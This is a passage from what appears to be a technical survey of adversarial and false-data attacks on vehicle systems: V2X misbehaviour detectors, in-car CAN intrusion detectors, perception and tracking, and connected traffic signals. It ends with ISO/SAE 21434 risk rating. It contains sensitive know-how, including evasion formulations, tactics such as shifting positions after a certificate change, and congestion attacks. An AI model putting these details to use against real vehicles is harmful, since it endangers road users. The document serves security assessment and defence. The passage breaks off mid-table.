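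Both rules need some tolerance, because even honest vehicles report positions with errors. If the satellite positioning error changes by one metre between two messages a tenth of a second apart, the implied speed is wrong by 10 metres per second. Designers can average over a longer period, which delays the alarm, or widen the tolerance, which lets an attacker falsify positions by a larger amount without triggering it.

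### What the VeReMi datasets contain and leave out

Van der Heijden and colleagues built VeReMi so that researchers could compare detectors on the same data. Its 225 simulations each cover 100 seconds of traffic in Luxembourg, with 35 to 519 vehicles. Each vehicle logs the messages it receives, and a separate file records every sender's true position. The attackers report a fixed position, a random position, their true position shifted by a fixed or random offset, or, after a period of normal driving, the same position repeatedly as if they had stopped.

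Two later versions of VeReMi add more attacks and more realistic traffic. In *VeReMi Extension*, Kamel, Wolf and colleagues (2020) added sensor errors and certificate changes. *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) describes a version with 19 attack types. In *VeReMi NextGen*, Hermann, Remmers and colleagues (2026) moved the simulation to Ingolstadt, designed six new attacks and used separate areas of the city for training and testing. They report that their attacks are harder to detect than those in the Extension.

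| Version | Attack types | Share of vehicles that attack | Sensor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeReMi (2018) | 5, all on position | 10%, 20% or 30% | No |
| VeReMi Extension (2020) | 19, on position, speed, timing and more | 30% | Yes |
| VeReMi NextGen (2026) | 15, also on heading and acceleration | 20% | Yes |

In all three versions, the attackers follow fixed formulas and do not adapt to the detector. Van der Heijden and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the dataset to test detection, not response. Hermann and colleagues add the attacks to the message logs after the traffic simulation has finished, so no car brakes for a false message and no attacker changes tactics after an alarm.

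The share of attackers is also far higher than expected on a real road, which makes alarms look more reliable than they would be there. Suppose a detector flags 95% of false messages and 1% of honest ones. If 20% of messages are false, 96% of its alarms are correct, but if only one message in 10,000 is false, fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

Labels also affect the results. The Extension has none, so *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection* had to create them by comparing each transmitted value with the true one. Other teams may use different criteria for what counts as false. VeReMi NextGen includes labels, but it counts an attacker's message as legitimate if every deviation is below a set threshold, so a detector is not penalized for missing an attacker who keeps each error small. According to VeReMi's *Datasets* page, only the 2018 version records received signal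 strength, which a detector could compare with the reported distance.

### False enough to mislead, normal enough to pass

A learned detector takes a series of recent messages from one sender and computes an anomaly score. If the score exceeds a threshold τ, it raises an alarm. An attacker who knows or can approximate the detector can search for false messages with a low score. With an image, the attacker only has to keep the change below a maximum size. With a message, the attacker also needs a minimum size, because a position that is wrong by ten centimetres passes every check but misleads nobody. The two conditions form one problem:

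minimise s(m), subject to h(m) ≥ H and m ∈ P

Here m is the series of false messages and s is its anomaly score. The function h measures the error the messages cause in the receiver, such as a drop in its calculated time to collision, and H is the smallest error that serves the attacker's purpose. P is the set of message series that have a valid format and describe a physically possible movement. The attack can succeed if the lowest achievable score is below τ, but if that score is above τ, the attacker must accept a smaller error or risk detection.

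The set P is much smaller than it first appears, because position, speed and acceleration all describe the same motion. Over a short interval Δt,

new position ≈ old position + speed × Δt

new speed ≈ old speed + acceleration × Δt

An attacker can fake a stop from 20 metres per second with a single message reporting zero speed if the receiver does not check messages for consistency. If it does, the false car has to brake at a rate that real brakes could achieve, say 8 metres per second squared. It then takes 2.5 seconds and 25 metres to stop. In that time the attacker sends 25 messages, containing 75 values for position, speed and acceleration along the road. Once the starting position and speed are fixed, the 25 accelerations determine the other 50 values. The delay also gives the receiver 2.5 seconds to compare the messages with its own sensors, if the sender is in view.

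Checking messages for consistency with each other does not detect a false starting position, because an attacker who shifts every position by the same amount leaves the differences between messages correct. A shift of 3.5 metres could make a car appear to be in the next lane. The attacker could begin the shift just after changing certificates, when the receiver has no earlier messages under the new identity for comparison.

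Shahriar and colleagues tested seven detectors against this attack, and all performed at about chance level. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen honest sample. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The seven detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.53 against constant position offsets. Shahriar and colleagues suggest adding the raw positions as an input or checking them against a map.

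### VehiGAN and its ensemble

Shahriar and colleagues' own detector, VehiGAN, uses generative adversarial networks. Each has a generator that produces artificial message data and a discriminator that learns to distinguish it from real data. After training, the discriminator serves as the detector. Its input covers ten successive messages and 12 quantities calculated from them, such as distance moved, speed and acceleration along each axis. These quantities help the network detect a mismatch between, for example, a change in position and the reported speed.

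The team trained 60 discriminators on about a million attack-free messages from simulated vehicles. They then ranked the discriminators on validation data that included attacks, and kept at most the top ten. For each check, VehiGAN picks some of these at random and averages their scores, so an attacker cannot be sure which discriminators will score a message.

VehiGAN achieved the best or joint-best score on 20 of 35 simulated misbehaviours. To two decimal places, the ten-network version beat every baseline on only seven, most of which involved false headings. Its average AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.93 for an autoencoder (a network that flags data it cannot reconstruct accurately) that used the same calculated quantities. The same type of autoencoder scored only 0.66 on the raw message fields, so the choice of inputs affected performance more than the choice of network.

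VehiGAN did worst on false accelerations, which Shahriar and colleagues attribute to unrealistic noise in the simulator. Without the six acceleration attacks, VehiGAN averages 0.94 and the autoencoder 0.93.

The team also tested two types of adversarial attack, both of which use the fast gradient sign method. An adversarial false positive attack changes honest data slightly to raise its anomaly score, so that the detector flags it. An adversarial false negative attack changes malicious data to lower its score, so that the detector accepts it. The table shows the share of honest data that the detectors flagged in the false positive tests. A perturbation budget ε of 0.01 corresponds to a change of about 1% in the values.

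| Test | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| No attack | Under 1% |
| Single networks, random noise, ε = 0.01 | No increase |
| Single networks, white-box attack, ε = 0.01 | About 50% on average; over 80% for the best network |
| Single networks, white-box attack, ε = 0.02 | Nearly 100% |
| Ensemble, attack built on its best network, ε = 0.01 | Mostly under 5% with at least five candidates and two in use |
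| Ensemble, attack built on all its networks | Under 5% in most versions with more than five candidates and at least five in use |

Shahriar and colleagues summarise the gain as an improvement of about 92% in the false positive rate. This is a relative reduction, so it takes an 80% rate down to about 6%. The ensemble works because an input that fools one of these networks rarely fools the others.

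However, the 92% measures resistance to false alarms, which are not the greatest danger on the road because they do not make a false message more believable. An insider can alter only the messages from a vehicle it controls, because signatures protect everyone else's. Making a detector flag the insider's own honest messages could waste investigators' time, make drivers distrust the system, or get an innocent owner's car revoked if the attacker has hacked it.

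Shahriar and colleagues report that even single networks were robust to attacks meant to cause false negatives, the more dangerous type of error. The altered messages overshot the range of normal data and still looked anomalous. This is weak evidence because the attack took only one step, and an iterative attack such as projected gradient descent might still succeed. The tests also gave the attacker unrealistic freedom by changing each calculated quantity separately, so some altered inputs may not correspond to any message a car could send.

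The extended 2025 article, *VehiGAN*, describes an attacker who sends malicious data and uses an adversarial perturbation to hide it. It reports the same lead on 20 of 35 misbehaviours and the same 92% gain.

The ordinary false alarm rate matters too, because a 1% rate would produce ten false alarms a second in a car receiving 1,000 messages a second. Shahriar and colleagues allow for stricter thresholds, and the strictest they mention would reduce this to one every ten seconds but miss more attacks.

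### Why high accuracy does not mean robustness

Accuracy is an average over the attacks in a test set, whereas robustness depends on the most successful attack an adversary can find. Suppose honest messages show a mismatch of up to 1 m/s between reported and implied speed, and every attack in a dataset shows at least 20 m/s. A detector with a threshold of 2 m/s and one with a threshold of 19 m/s would both score 100%, but an attacker could get a mismatch of 18 m/s past the second and only 2 m/s past the first. Testing on this dataset would not reveal the difference because it contains no attacks with mismatches between the two thresholds.

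In *Adversarial Robustness Evaluation of Learning-Based V2X Misbehavior Detection Systems*, Shah (2026) tested four detector configurations against altered messages from VeReMi and its Extension. The messages were processed to satisfy rules on location, motion, timing and agreement between fields. Even with these limits, attackers could often evade detectors that had near-perfect accuracy in ordinary tests. Training several copies of a classifier on different samples of the data and combining their outputs did not consistently help. VehiGAN's success with an ensemble may therefore depend on its particular networks or on the weak attacks it faced.

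*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (Sedar and Kalalas, 2026) studies detectors that receive incomplete data, for example because buildings block the radio or packets collide. Sedar and Kalalas trained a detector by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct decisions and penalises errors. The detector bases each decision on recent messages and its own earlier decisions. They compared it with XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees.

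The effect of missing data depended on the attack. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected, with 1 being perfect. When 20% of values were missing at random, the reinforcement-learning detector's F1 score for a constant false position fell from 0.98 to 0.58, about the same as XGBoost's 0.59. For delayed messages, the reinforcement-learning detector's score fell only from 0.82 to 0.78. When the gaps followed a pattern, its scores stayed at 0.80 or above for every attack.

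Sedar and Kalalas then let an attacker fill the gaps with values close to the average of normal traffic. The attacker needed basic statistics about that traffic but no access to the model. The test used random false speeds, which both detectors had identified almost perfectly when the data was complete.

| Detector | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
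| Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 0.88–0.93 | 58–78% |
| XGBoost | 0.99 | 0.86–0.99 | 0.3–35% |

The detector with slightly higher accuracy before the attack was much easier to evade. Its accuracy under attack still looks fairly high because most messages in the dataset are honest and the attack leaves many of the false ones unchanged. If 30% of all messages were false and three-quarters of those evaded detection, accuracy could not exceed 78%. The success rate therefore probably counts only the data the attacker altered, not every false message.

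The result does not make XGBoost safer in general, because it did worse than the reinforcement-learning detector in another test, where the attacker suppressed some of the values that the detectors relied on. XGBoost's F1 score dropped abruptly from 0.98 to 0.83, while the other detector's fell gradually to 0.93. Both tests assume an attacker who can write into the data that the detector receives. An ordinary insider controls only its own messages and usually cannot choose how a receiver fills gaps in the data.

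The reinforcement-learning detector also identified constant position offsets, which all of Shahriar and colleagues' detectors missed, with an F1 score of 0.98. It was trained on labelled attacks, so it may have learned which positions are normal in one simulated city, or the particular offsets in the dataset. An assessor should repeat the test with a new location and a different offset before relying on the score.

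### Falsified travel traces

The same two conditions apply to attacks on other vehicle data. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *The Security of Internet of Vehicles Network*, attacked trajectory mode detection models, which infer from a GPS trace how someone is travelling, for example by car or on foot. They used two white-box gradient methods and a black-box method that changes very few values. Small changes made the models give wrong answers with high confidence.

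The study used dynamic time warping to measure how closely the altered traces resembled the originals. This method aligns two sequences, even if one runs faster in places, and then adds up the remaining distances. A small total does not guarantee that a vehicle could have driven the altered trace. If a trace has one point per second and the attacker moves a single point forward by 5 metres, the implied speed rises by 5 metres per second and then falls by 10. That is a deceleration of about 1 g, which a simple physical check could flag. The study shows that the models are vulnerable, but an attack on a system with such checks would have to spread the change over many points.

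### Evading detectors inside the car

Intrusion detectors on a car's internal CAN network look for false messages between its computers. Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, tested six of them against an attacker who already controls one computer on the network. The attacker starts with a malicious message x and looks for the closest message x′ that the detector accepts:

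minimise d(x′, x), subject to F(x′) = 0 and x′ ∈ D

Here d is the distance between the messages, F is 0 if the detector raises no alarm, and D is the set of valid messages. A white-box attacker knows the detector and its training data. A grey-box attacker has only the training data, and a black-box attacker has only data from a similar vehicle. In the last two cases, the attacker uses a substitute model to build the message and relies on the attack transferring to the real detector.

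The table gives averages over all the attacks and datasets in the study. The middle column shows how much the most effective of three methods reduced the share of malicious messages detected.

| Attacker's knowledge | Average drop in detection rate, most effective method | Average detection rate under attack, most robust detector |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | 31 percentage points | 71% |
| Grey-box | 10 percentage points | 72% |
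| Black-box | 10 percentage points | 73% |

An attacker with the training data did almost no better than one with data from a similar car. Keeping the model secret therefore protects the detector more than keeping its training data secret. However, results varied widely around the averages. All six detectors initially caught every malicious message in recorded attacks that falsified engine speed. A black-box attack that changed the values by less than 1% of their range on average cut the detection rate to about 15% for five detectors, while the sixth still caught every message. When the recorded attacks falsified the gear instead, no black-box attack reduced detection by more than 14 percentage points.

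Altering a malicious message to evade the detector often made the attack ineffective. The formula keeps the altered message close to the malicious one but does not require it to have the same effect on the car. In several tests, the altered signal ended up almost identical to what the genuine computer would have sent, so the detector raised no alarm, but the attack no longer did anything. A published evasion rate therefore overstates the danger unless the researchers also check that the altered messages still do harm.

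Retraining a detector on adversarial examples can make it much harder to evade, at least with known methods. Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025), in *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness*, built a detector for false messages related to braking and engine control. Before retraining, their white-box attack evaded the detector about 99% of the time. After retraining, the detector correctly classified about 99% of adversarial examples from four methods and still had about 99% accuracy on ordinary data. An attacker who designs a new method to evade the retrained detector could do better than these four. Longari and colleagues also warn that retraining may cause more false alarms, which could make a detector unusable in a car.

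Time also limits the attacker, because Longari and colleagues' methods may need up to 50 steps to alter a message, which is too slow for live CAN traffic. They therefore prepared sequences in advance and looked for moments when the preceding traffic matched the traffic each sequence was prepared for. For two of the 12 message types, whose values change slowly, a single sequence could fit at up to about 1,800 moments. These attacks succeeded 95% of the time when an average of 38 preceding messages matched. For the other ten types, suitable moments were rare. All these tests used recorded traffic, in which the car cannot react to injected messages, so the success rates measure evasion of the detector, not control over the vehicle.

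## Tracing a false input through to driving and traffic

A model's wrong output becomes a hazard only if it changes how a vehicle moves. Tracking, planning and control may first absorb the error, delay its effect or magnify it. An attack's success rate against the detector therefore cannot show how often a car would brake unnecessarily or fail to stop.

### How later stages absorb, delay or magnify an error

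In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether hiding a stop sign from a car's detector also makes the car run it. They used the same three sign-hiding attacks that later failed against most production cars. They filmed the altered signs on a real road, measured how often four detectors found them at each distance, and made a simulated car miss the sign at the same rates. The attacks had success rates of up to 71% against the detectors, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

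Part of the explanation is that the 71% is an average over distances from 4 to 45 metres. The detector could not detect any sign beyond about 20 metres, so by the same count it missed even the unaltered sign 66% of the time.

Tracking compensated for many of the remaining missed detections. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to brake, so the tracker must still have the sign at that distance. Under one of the other attacks, the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. Apollo's tracker deletes an object only after six missed frames in a row. If each frame has an independent 10% chance of a miss, the probability of six in a row is one in a million. Real misses tend to come in runs, but the simulation drew them at random, so it may overstate how reliable tracking is.

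Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work best at the distances where failing to detect the stop sign would leave the car unable to brake in time. With the redesigned attacks, the car drove through the stop sign in about 70% of runs on average. At 35 mph, one of them succeeded in all ten runs, although its overall success rate against the detector was only 62%.

The car's braking and tracker settings also affected the results. Against the original version of that attack, the car always stopped if it could brake at 6 metres per second squared. When it could brake at only 3.4, it ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. Braking from 35 mph at the lower rate takes about 36 metres instead of 20, so the car has to detect the sign from farther away, where the attack works better. Pedestrians had less protection than signs. A published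 attack that uses a patterned T-shirt to hide the wearer from detection, tested without any redesign, caused a collision in every run at 30 mph with one detector.

Tracking also delays the effect of detection errors. Apollo's tracker needs four consecutive detections before it accepts an object, so a false car that appears for only three frames has no effect. One research tracker keeps an object for 40 frames after losing it, which is two seconds at 20 frames a second. A car with spatial memorisation keeps a detected sign in memory until it has passed the sign's location.

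An attacker who targets the tracker can turn a few wrong detections into a lasting error. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, found that an attack on detection alone must fool the detector more than 98% of the time to affect tracking. Their own attack used false detections to mislead the tracker. With an average of three altered frames, it succeeded nearly every time, while attacks on detection alone succeeded at most 25% of the time. The half-metre shifts that made simulated cars brake also worked through the tracker.

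### Measuring the effect on driving and traffic

Each measure of harm misses something, so an assessor needs several.

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary braking | Deceleration with no real obstacle | The danger depends on who is following |
| Minimum distance | The smallest gap to another road user | The gap is small in any slow queue |
| Time to collision | The gap divided by the closing speed | It assumes that nobody brakes or turns |
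| Collision or violation rate | The share of runs that end in a crash or broken rule | Some runs may fail without an attack |
| Travel delay | Actual travel time minus the time at the speed limit | An average hides who has to wait |
| Peak age of information | The age of the newest message just before the next one arrives | Fresh information can still be false |

If a car is 24 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, the time to collision is 2.4 seconds. At a closing speed of 16 metres per second, it is 1.5 seconds, a common threshold for a dangerous encounter. When messages are sent at regular intervals, peak age is the interval plus the transmission time. Ten messages a second with a transmission time of 20 milliseconds give a peak age of 120 milliseconds.

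Combined scores need particular care. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, tested two end-to-end driving systems in CARLA, a driving simulator, using this formula:

driving score = percentage of route completed × infraction penalty

Each infraction multiplies the score by a factor below one, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but commits both infractions scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42, while a car that stops safely after a tenth of the route scores 10. Sahu and colleagues simulated blurred images, electromagnetic interference and false objects in the camera data, leaving the other sensors untouched. The score fell by up to 99% on a 1,130-metre route, and even intermittent attacks caused severe failures. A car stuck at the start also gets a very low score, so an assessor would need the collision counts as well to judge the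 danger.

The timing of a failure matters as well. *ReasonBreak* (2026) reports attacks on two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model that reasons about a scene and plans a path. In closed-loop tests, attacks on the planned path succeeded 72% of the time against the first version and 48% against the later one. In some runs the car left its lane or the road even without an attack, and the attack made this happen sooner, an effect that a simple count of failures would miss.

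### An attacker who plans several steps ahead

In these tests, researchers choose an attack in advance and record the result. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) instead models an attacker who keeps trying as the car's situation changes. It describes the car as a state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them. Its example has six states: stopped, accelerating, lane keeping, decelerating, passing and parking. The attacker knows this structure but has only limited influence over the models the car uses in each state.

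In state s, the attacker chooses an action b and forces it with probability α. If the attempt fails, the car does what it would have done anyway, taking each action a with probability P(a | s). The probability of moving to state s′ is

T(s, b, s′) = α × [b leads to s′] + (1 − α) × Σ P(a | s) × [a leads to s′]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if false. The sum is over all actions available in that state. Standard methods for Markov decision processes (problems of choosing actions when outcomes are uncertain) then give the attacker's best action in every state.

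A simplified example with invented probabilities shows why the attacker's best action depends on later states. Suppose the car is in lane keeping, the attacker wants it to stop, and a failed attempt leaves the state unchanged. A step with success probability p then takes 1/p attempts on average.

| Route to "stopped" | Success chance of each step | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Through "decelerating" | 0.6, then 0.5 | 1/0.6 + 1/0.5 = 3.7 |
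| Through "decelerating", with the second step hardened | 0.6, then 0.1 | 1/0.6 + 1/0.1 = 11.7 |
| Through "parking" | 0.3, then 0.9 | 1/0.3 + 1/0.9 = 4.4 |

The attacker starts with the route through "decelerating". Hardening the second step of that route makes the route three times as long, but the attacker switches to "parking", so the attack takes less than one extra step on average. The attacker's best action in lane keeping changes, even though the defender changed nothing in that state.

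The result also depends on how the car recovers. If a failed second attempt always returns the car to lane keeping, the attacker has to start again. In that case, without hardening, the route through "decelerating" takes 5.3 steps on average and the route through "parking" takes 4.8, so the attacker would choose "parking" from the start.

Choi and colleagues present the model as work in progress. It gives each attempt a fixed chance of success, although an attacker watching the road could wait for a good moment. It also ignores attempts that cause a different error from the intended one. Applying the model to a real car would require measured probabilities, which are much harder to obtain than the state machine's structure. Even without those probabilities, an assessor can use the model to look for other routes to a dangerous state before paying to harden one.

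### From false messages to collisions

In *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026) connected a traffic simulator to a radio network simulator to test V2X attacks in a closed loop. When a false message reaches other cars over the simulated radio, some change speed, and the next messages they send include their new movement. Recorded datasets such as VeReMi cannot show this feedback.

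The framework has 76 attacks in nine groups, ranging from false speeds to invented vehicles. Receiving cars run one application that follows the reported movement of the car ahead, another that brakes for emergency-braking warnings, and a third that reacts to possible collisions at junctions. If these produce different target speeds, the emergency-braking application takes priority, followed by the junction application. Each test simulated an hour with 1,870 vehicles, of which 374 were attackers and 150 others acted on the messages they received.

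The team used the logs to trace individual crashes. In one case, a stationary car reported a speed of 46 metres per second. The car behind accelerated and hit it two seconds later at 6.6 metres per second. In another, a stationary attacker claimed to be accelerating, which led a second car to start moving. The second car reported its movement, and a third car accelerated in response. Misbehaviour detection in the third car would not have flagged that report, because it was true.

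The totals are less informative. False speeds and related attacks raised collisions from 66 to 105, but only 17 of the 105 involved a car acting on a false message at the time. The other nine attack tests, including one that combined all the groups, produced between 60 and 76 collisions. If collisions are independent events, two runs without an attack could easily differ by ten, so these nine results do not show an effect. Gaber and colleagues also point to an 8% rise, from 794 to 861, in encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds when attackers reported false vehicle sizes. That rise could also be chance, because the team ran each test only once.

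Sixty-six collisions in an hour without an attack is also far from normal traffic. The simulator's own safe-speed check was off whenever a car followed an application's command, and no camera or radar could override the command. The framework can show how a false message leads to a crash, but not how often this would happen on a real road.

### One deceived car and a crowded radio channel

A deceived car can also affect others by sending false warnings. *PHANTOM* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) studied road markings that look like a vehicle from an approaching car's camera. In simulation, detectors began to mistake the marking for a vehicle within about ten metres, which left 0.4 to 0.6 seconds to react at 30 to 40 mph. The deceived car then brakes hard and broadcasts an emergency warning with a valid signature.

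In a simulated network of 60 vehicles, the false warnings raised the peak age of information from 170 to 287 milliseconds, an increase of 68%. With 120 vehicles, it rose to 321 milliseconds, an increase of 89%. At 20 metres per second, a car covers 3.4 metres in 170 milliseconds and 6.4 metres in 321, so the attack adds about three metres to the distance a car can travel before its next update arrives.

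These figures depend heavily on how Shuvo and Hossain modelled the warnings. Cars in their simulation send one message a second normally and ten in an emergency. Real cars typically send ten a second already, so a false emergency would add much less traffic. Even in the simulation, one deceived car among 60 would raise the total only from 60 to 69 messages a second, so a large increase requires many other cars to switch to the emergency rate too.

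The starting value of 170 milliseconds is also hard to explain. If each car sends one message a second, the peak age of its information must be at least 1,000 milliseconds, unless the measure pools messages from several cars. Until the radio channel fills up, sending messages more often should make information fresher, not older. The study tested the markings and the network in separate simulators, so the network test assumed the deception instead of reproducing it. The study makes a good case for examining how false warnings spread, but the 68–89% figure is not a forecast for real traffic.

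### Driving software in the cloud

Some autonomous driving systems send camera images to a remote server, which returns steering and speed commands. In *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026) built a small version of such a system with a Duckiebot, a miniature robot car, on a track with three stop signs. A white-box attacker on the server altered each image before object detection. Using projected gradient descent, the attacker reduced the share of real objects detected from 68% to 15% and the share of detections that were correct from 73% to 22%.

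They then attacked the connection without altering any images. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, the robot still stopped at all three signs, but at 150 milliseconds it missed all three. When the network lost 2% or 5% of packets, the robot stopped only at the first sign. The results for 0.5% packet loss are inconsistent, with three correct stops in the text but a missed third sign in the table.

An attacker who only delays data needs no knowledge of the model, and encryption does not prevent the delay. The thresholds do not carry over directly to road cars, because a car at 20 metres per second travels three metres in 150 milliseconds, much farther than a miniature robot, and has different brakes and control software. Al Islam and El-Wakeel conclude that image attacks and network faults together make driving less stable. However, they scored the image attacks only on detection and the network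 faults only on driving, so their results do not measure the combined effect.

### Congesting connected traffic signals

False data can also disrupt traffic without deceiving any car. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, studied I-SIG, a US-funded system that sets traffic lights using messages from approaching vehicles. Field tests in Arizona and California had shown that it reduced total delay by 26.6%. In simulation, false messages from one vehicle with valid credentials could raise the delay by up to 68.1%. Compared with an intersection without I-SIG, the result is

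(1 − 0.266) × (1 + 0.681) = 1.234

or 23.4% more delay. I-SIG calculates its plans with a fixed optimisation method, not a learned model, so these messages are false data but not adversarial examples.

One vehicle has this much influence because the roadside computer has only a few seconds to plan, so by default it looks just two stages ahead and tries to serve every approaching vehicle within them. A false vehicle that appears to arrive very late can therefore keep a light green when no real vehicle needs it. When every vehicle was connected, planning five stages ahead cut the extra delay from 67% to 5% in tests with real traffic counts.

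With fewer connected vehicles, the longer, five-stage plan made the attack worse. I-SIG has to estimate how many unconnected vehicles are waiting, and it assumes the queue extends back to the last stopped car that reports its position, so a false report can create a long imaginary queue. When 25% to 75% of vehicles were connected, the attack increased delay by 133% to 193% with five stages, compared with 46% to 64% with two. Queues for left turns spilled into other lanes and blocked whole approaches. At the worst-affected approach in one run, 22% of drivers spent more than seven minutes on a stretch that normally took half a minute.

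Chen and colleagues assumed the attacker knew the control software. In *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks* (Huang, Wong and colleagues, 2020), the attacker instead learned to imitate the software by observing vehicle messages and signal timings. One false vehicle per attack raised total delay at a simulated intersection by 19%, and up to ten raised it by 23%. Keeping the software secret therefore offers limited protection.

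Shen, Wan and colleagues, in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, proposed comparing vehicles' messages with data from roadside sensors. Traffic cameras typically cover about 100 metres, while radio messages arrive from 300 metres or more, so the system uses models of normal driving to check the more distant vehicles. In simulation it caught at least 95% of attacks with a false positive rate of 7% or less. It works better if it can wait a few seconds for vehicles to come into view, which is acceptable because the congestion takes about 18 minutes to build up.

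In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) simulated an intersection in Cologne with signals controlled by a learned model. The attacker could add up to ten false vehicles to each of two lanes, which raised the average wait from 5.3 to 15.4 seconds. Nearly all the extra waiting fell on the other approaches, where the average wait rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds, while the attacker's own approach became slightly faster.

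The attacker needed no machine learning to achieve this. Reporting the longest allowed queue every time raised the average wait to 17.5 seconds, and knowing the controller's weights gave almost no advantage. The attack requires up to 20 false vehicles, so its feasibility depends on whether the system accepts a summary from one device or counts individual certificates. A car with 20 valid certificates might pass even the stricter check. The attacked controller still performed much better than a fixed timetable, which produced an average wait of 38.9 seconds. The operator would lose about a third of the learned controller's benefit.

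All these attacks change the timing of lights without showing green to conflicting streams of traffic. Huang and colleagues rule out conflicting greens because hardware monitors in the roadside cabinet prevent them. *A Systematic Security Analysis of Traffic Signal Controllers* (Gao and Liu, 2026) reports 17 flaws in three controllers, two of which had been through field trials. Messages from traffic detectors alone could trigger four of the flaws, and one of these briefly gave two conflicting streams a green light in the software's output. The test did not include the hardware monitors, so this does not prove that drivers would ever see both lights green, but it gives city engineers a reason to test the monitors.

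### What simulation, test tracks and road tests can show

| Setting | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Crashes, rare situations and effects across a whole road network, over many runs | The result is only as good as the models of sensors, radio and driving |
| Small robot or hardware test bench | Real processing times, camera noise and network delays | Speed, braking and surroundings differ from those of a road car |
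| Test track | How a production car responds to a staged attack | Few runs, with little other traffic |
| Public road | Normal traffic, ordinary errors and false alarms | Staging a dangerous attack would put people at risk |

Sahu and colleagues chose simulation because covering the same situations with a real vehicle would be expensive. Simulation also makes it practical to repeat a test enough times to estimate the violation rate more precisely. If a test car completes ten runs without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. After 300 runs without one, the upper limit is about 1%. But repeating a simulation doesn't correct wrong assumptions about the sensors or brakes.

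Researchers can combine settings to get around some of these limits. Wang, Luo and colleagues measured detection on a real road and simulated the driving, while Chen and colleagues filmed an intersection for an hour and fed the traffic counts into their simulator. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that can run closed-loop tests on the driving software alone, with its hardware or in a complete vehicle. An assessor could use such a platform to search for dangerous cases in simulation and then repeat the worst on a track. A track test can also uncover behaviour nobody thought to simulate, such as the spatial memorisation researchers found in production cars.

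## Rating the risk and meeting the rules

A carmaker cannot defend equally against every attack that has worked in a simulator or on a test track, so it has to rank them. The usual procedure is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which comes from ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. In Europe, regulators check the result before a new model goes on sale.

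### The steps of the assessment

The procedure has six main steps, as Breier and Hou (2026) describe in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*:

1. The team lists the assets and the property of each that needs protection, such as the integrity of the object list that the planning software receives.
2. It describes damage scenarios, meaning harm to road users, and rates the impact of each as negligible, moderate, major or severe. The categories are safety, financial, operational and privacy.
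3. It describes threat scenarios, which explain how an attacker could compromise an asset and cause the damage.
4. It works out the attack paths, the sequences of steps that would carry out each threat, and rates their feasibility from very low to high. If several paths lead to the same threat, the standard's example uses the most feasible one.
5. It combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.
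6. It decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. If it shares the risk, or retains it because of some assumption, it records the reasons.

The team also collects its results in a cybersecurity case, which is an argument with supporting documents. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) lists this case among the standard's recommendations.

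Feasibility measures how little effort an attack takes, not how likely anyone is to attempt it, as *Attack Feasibility*, a glossary entry from the software vendor itemis, explains. The most detailed of the standard's three example methods adds up points for five factors, with more points meaning more effort.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
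| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

A total of 0–13 means high feasibility, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low and 25 or more very low. For a severe impact, these ratings give risk values of 5, 4, 3 and 2 in the standard's example matrix, which *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) reproduces. A negligible impact always gives a risk value of 1.

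### A worked example: hard braking on a motorway

Suppose a false input makes a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) brake at 8 metres per second squared. Another car is following 30 metres behind at the same speed. Its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, but the cars still collide 3.25 seconds after the first one began braking, with a speed difference of 12 metres per second (43 km/h). People could die in such a crash, especially if the second vehicle is a lorry, so a severe rating is reasonable.

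The scores below are illustrative, and another team could defend different ones. They are based on the assumption that both attackers start from published research and need up to a month to adapt it to the target.

| Factor | Roadside attacker | Insider vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
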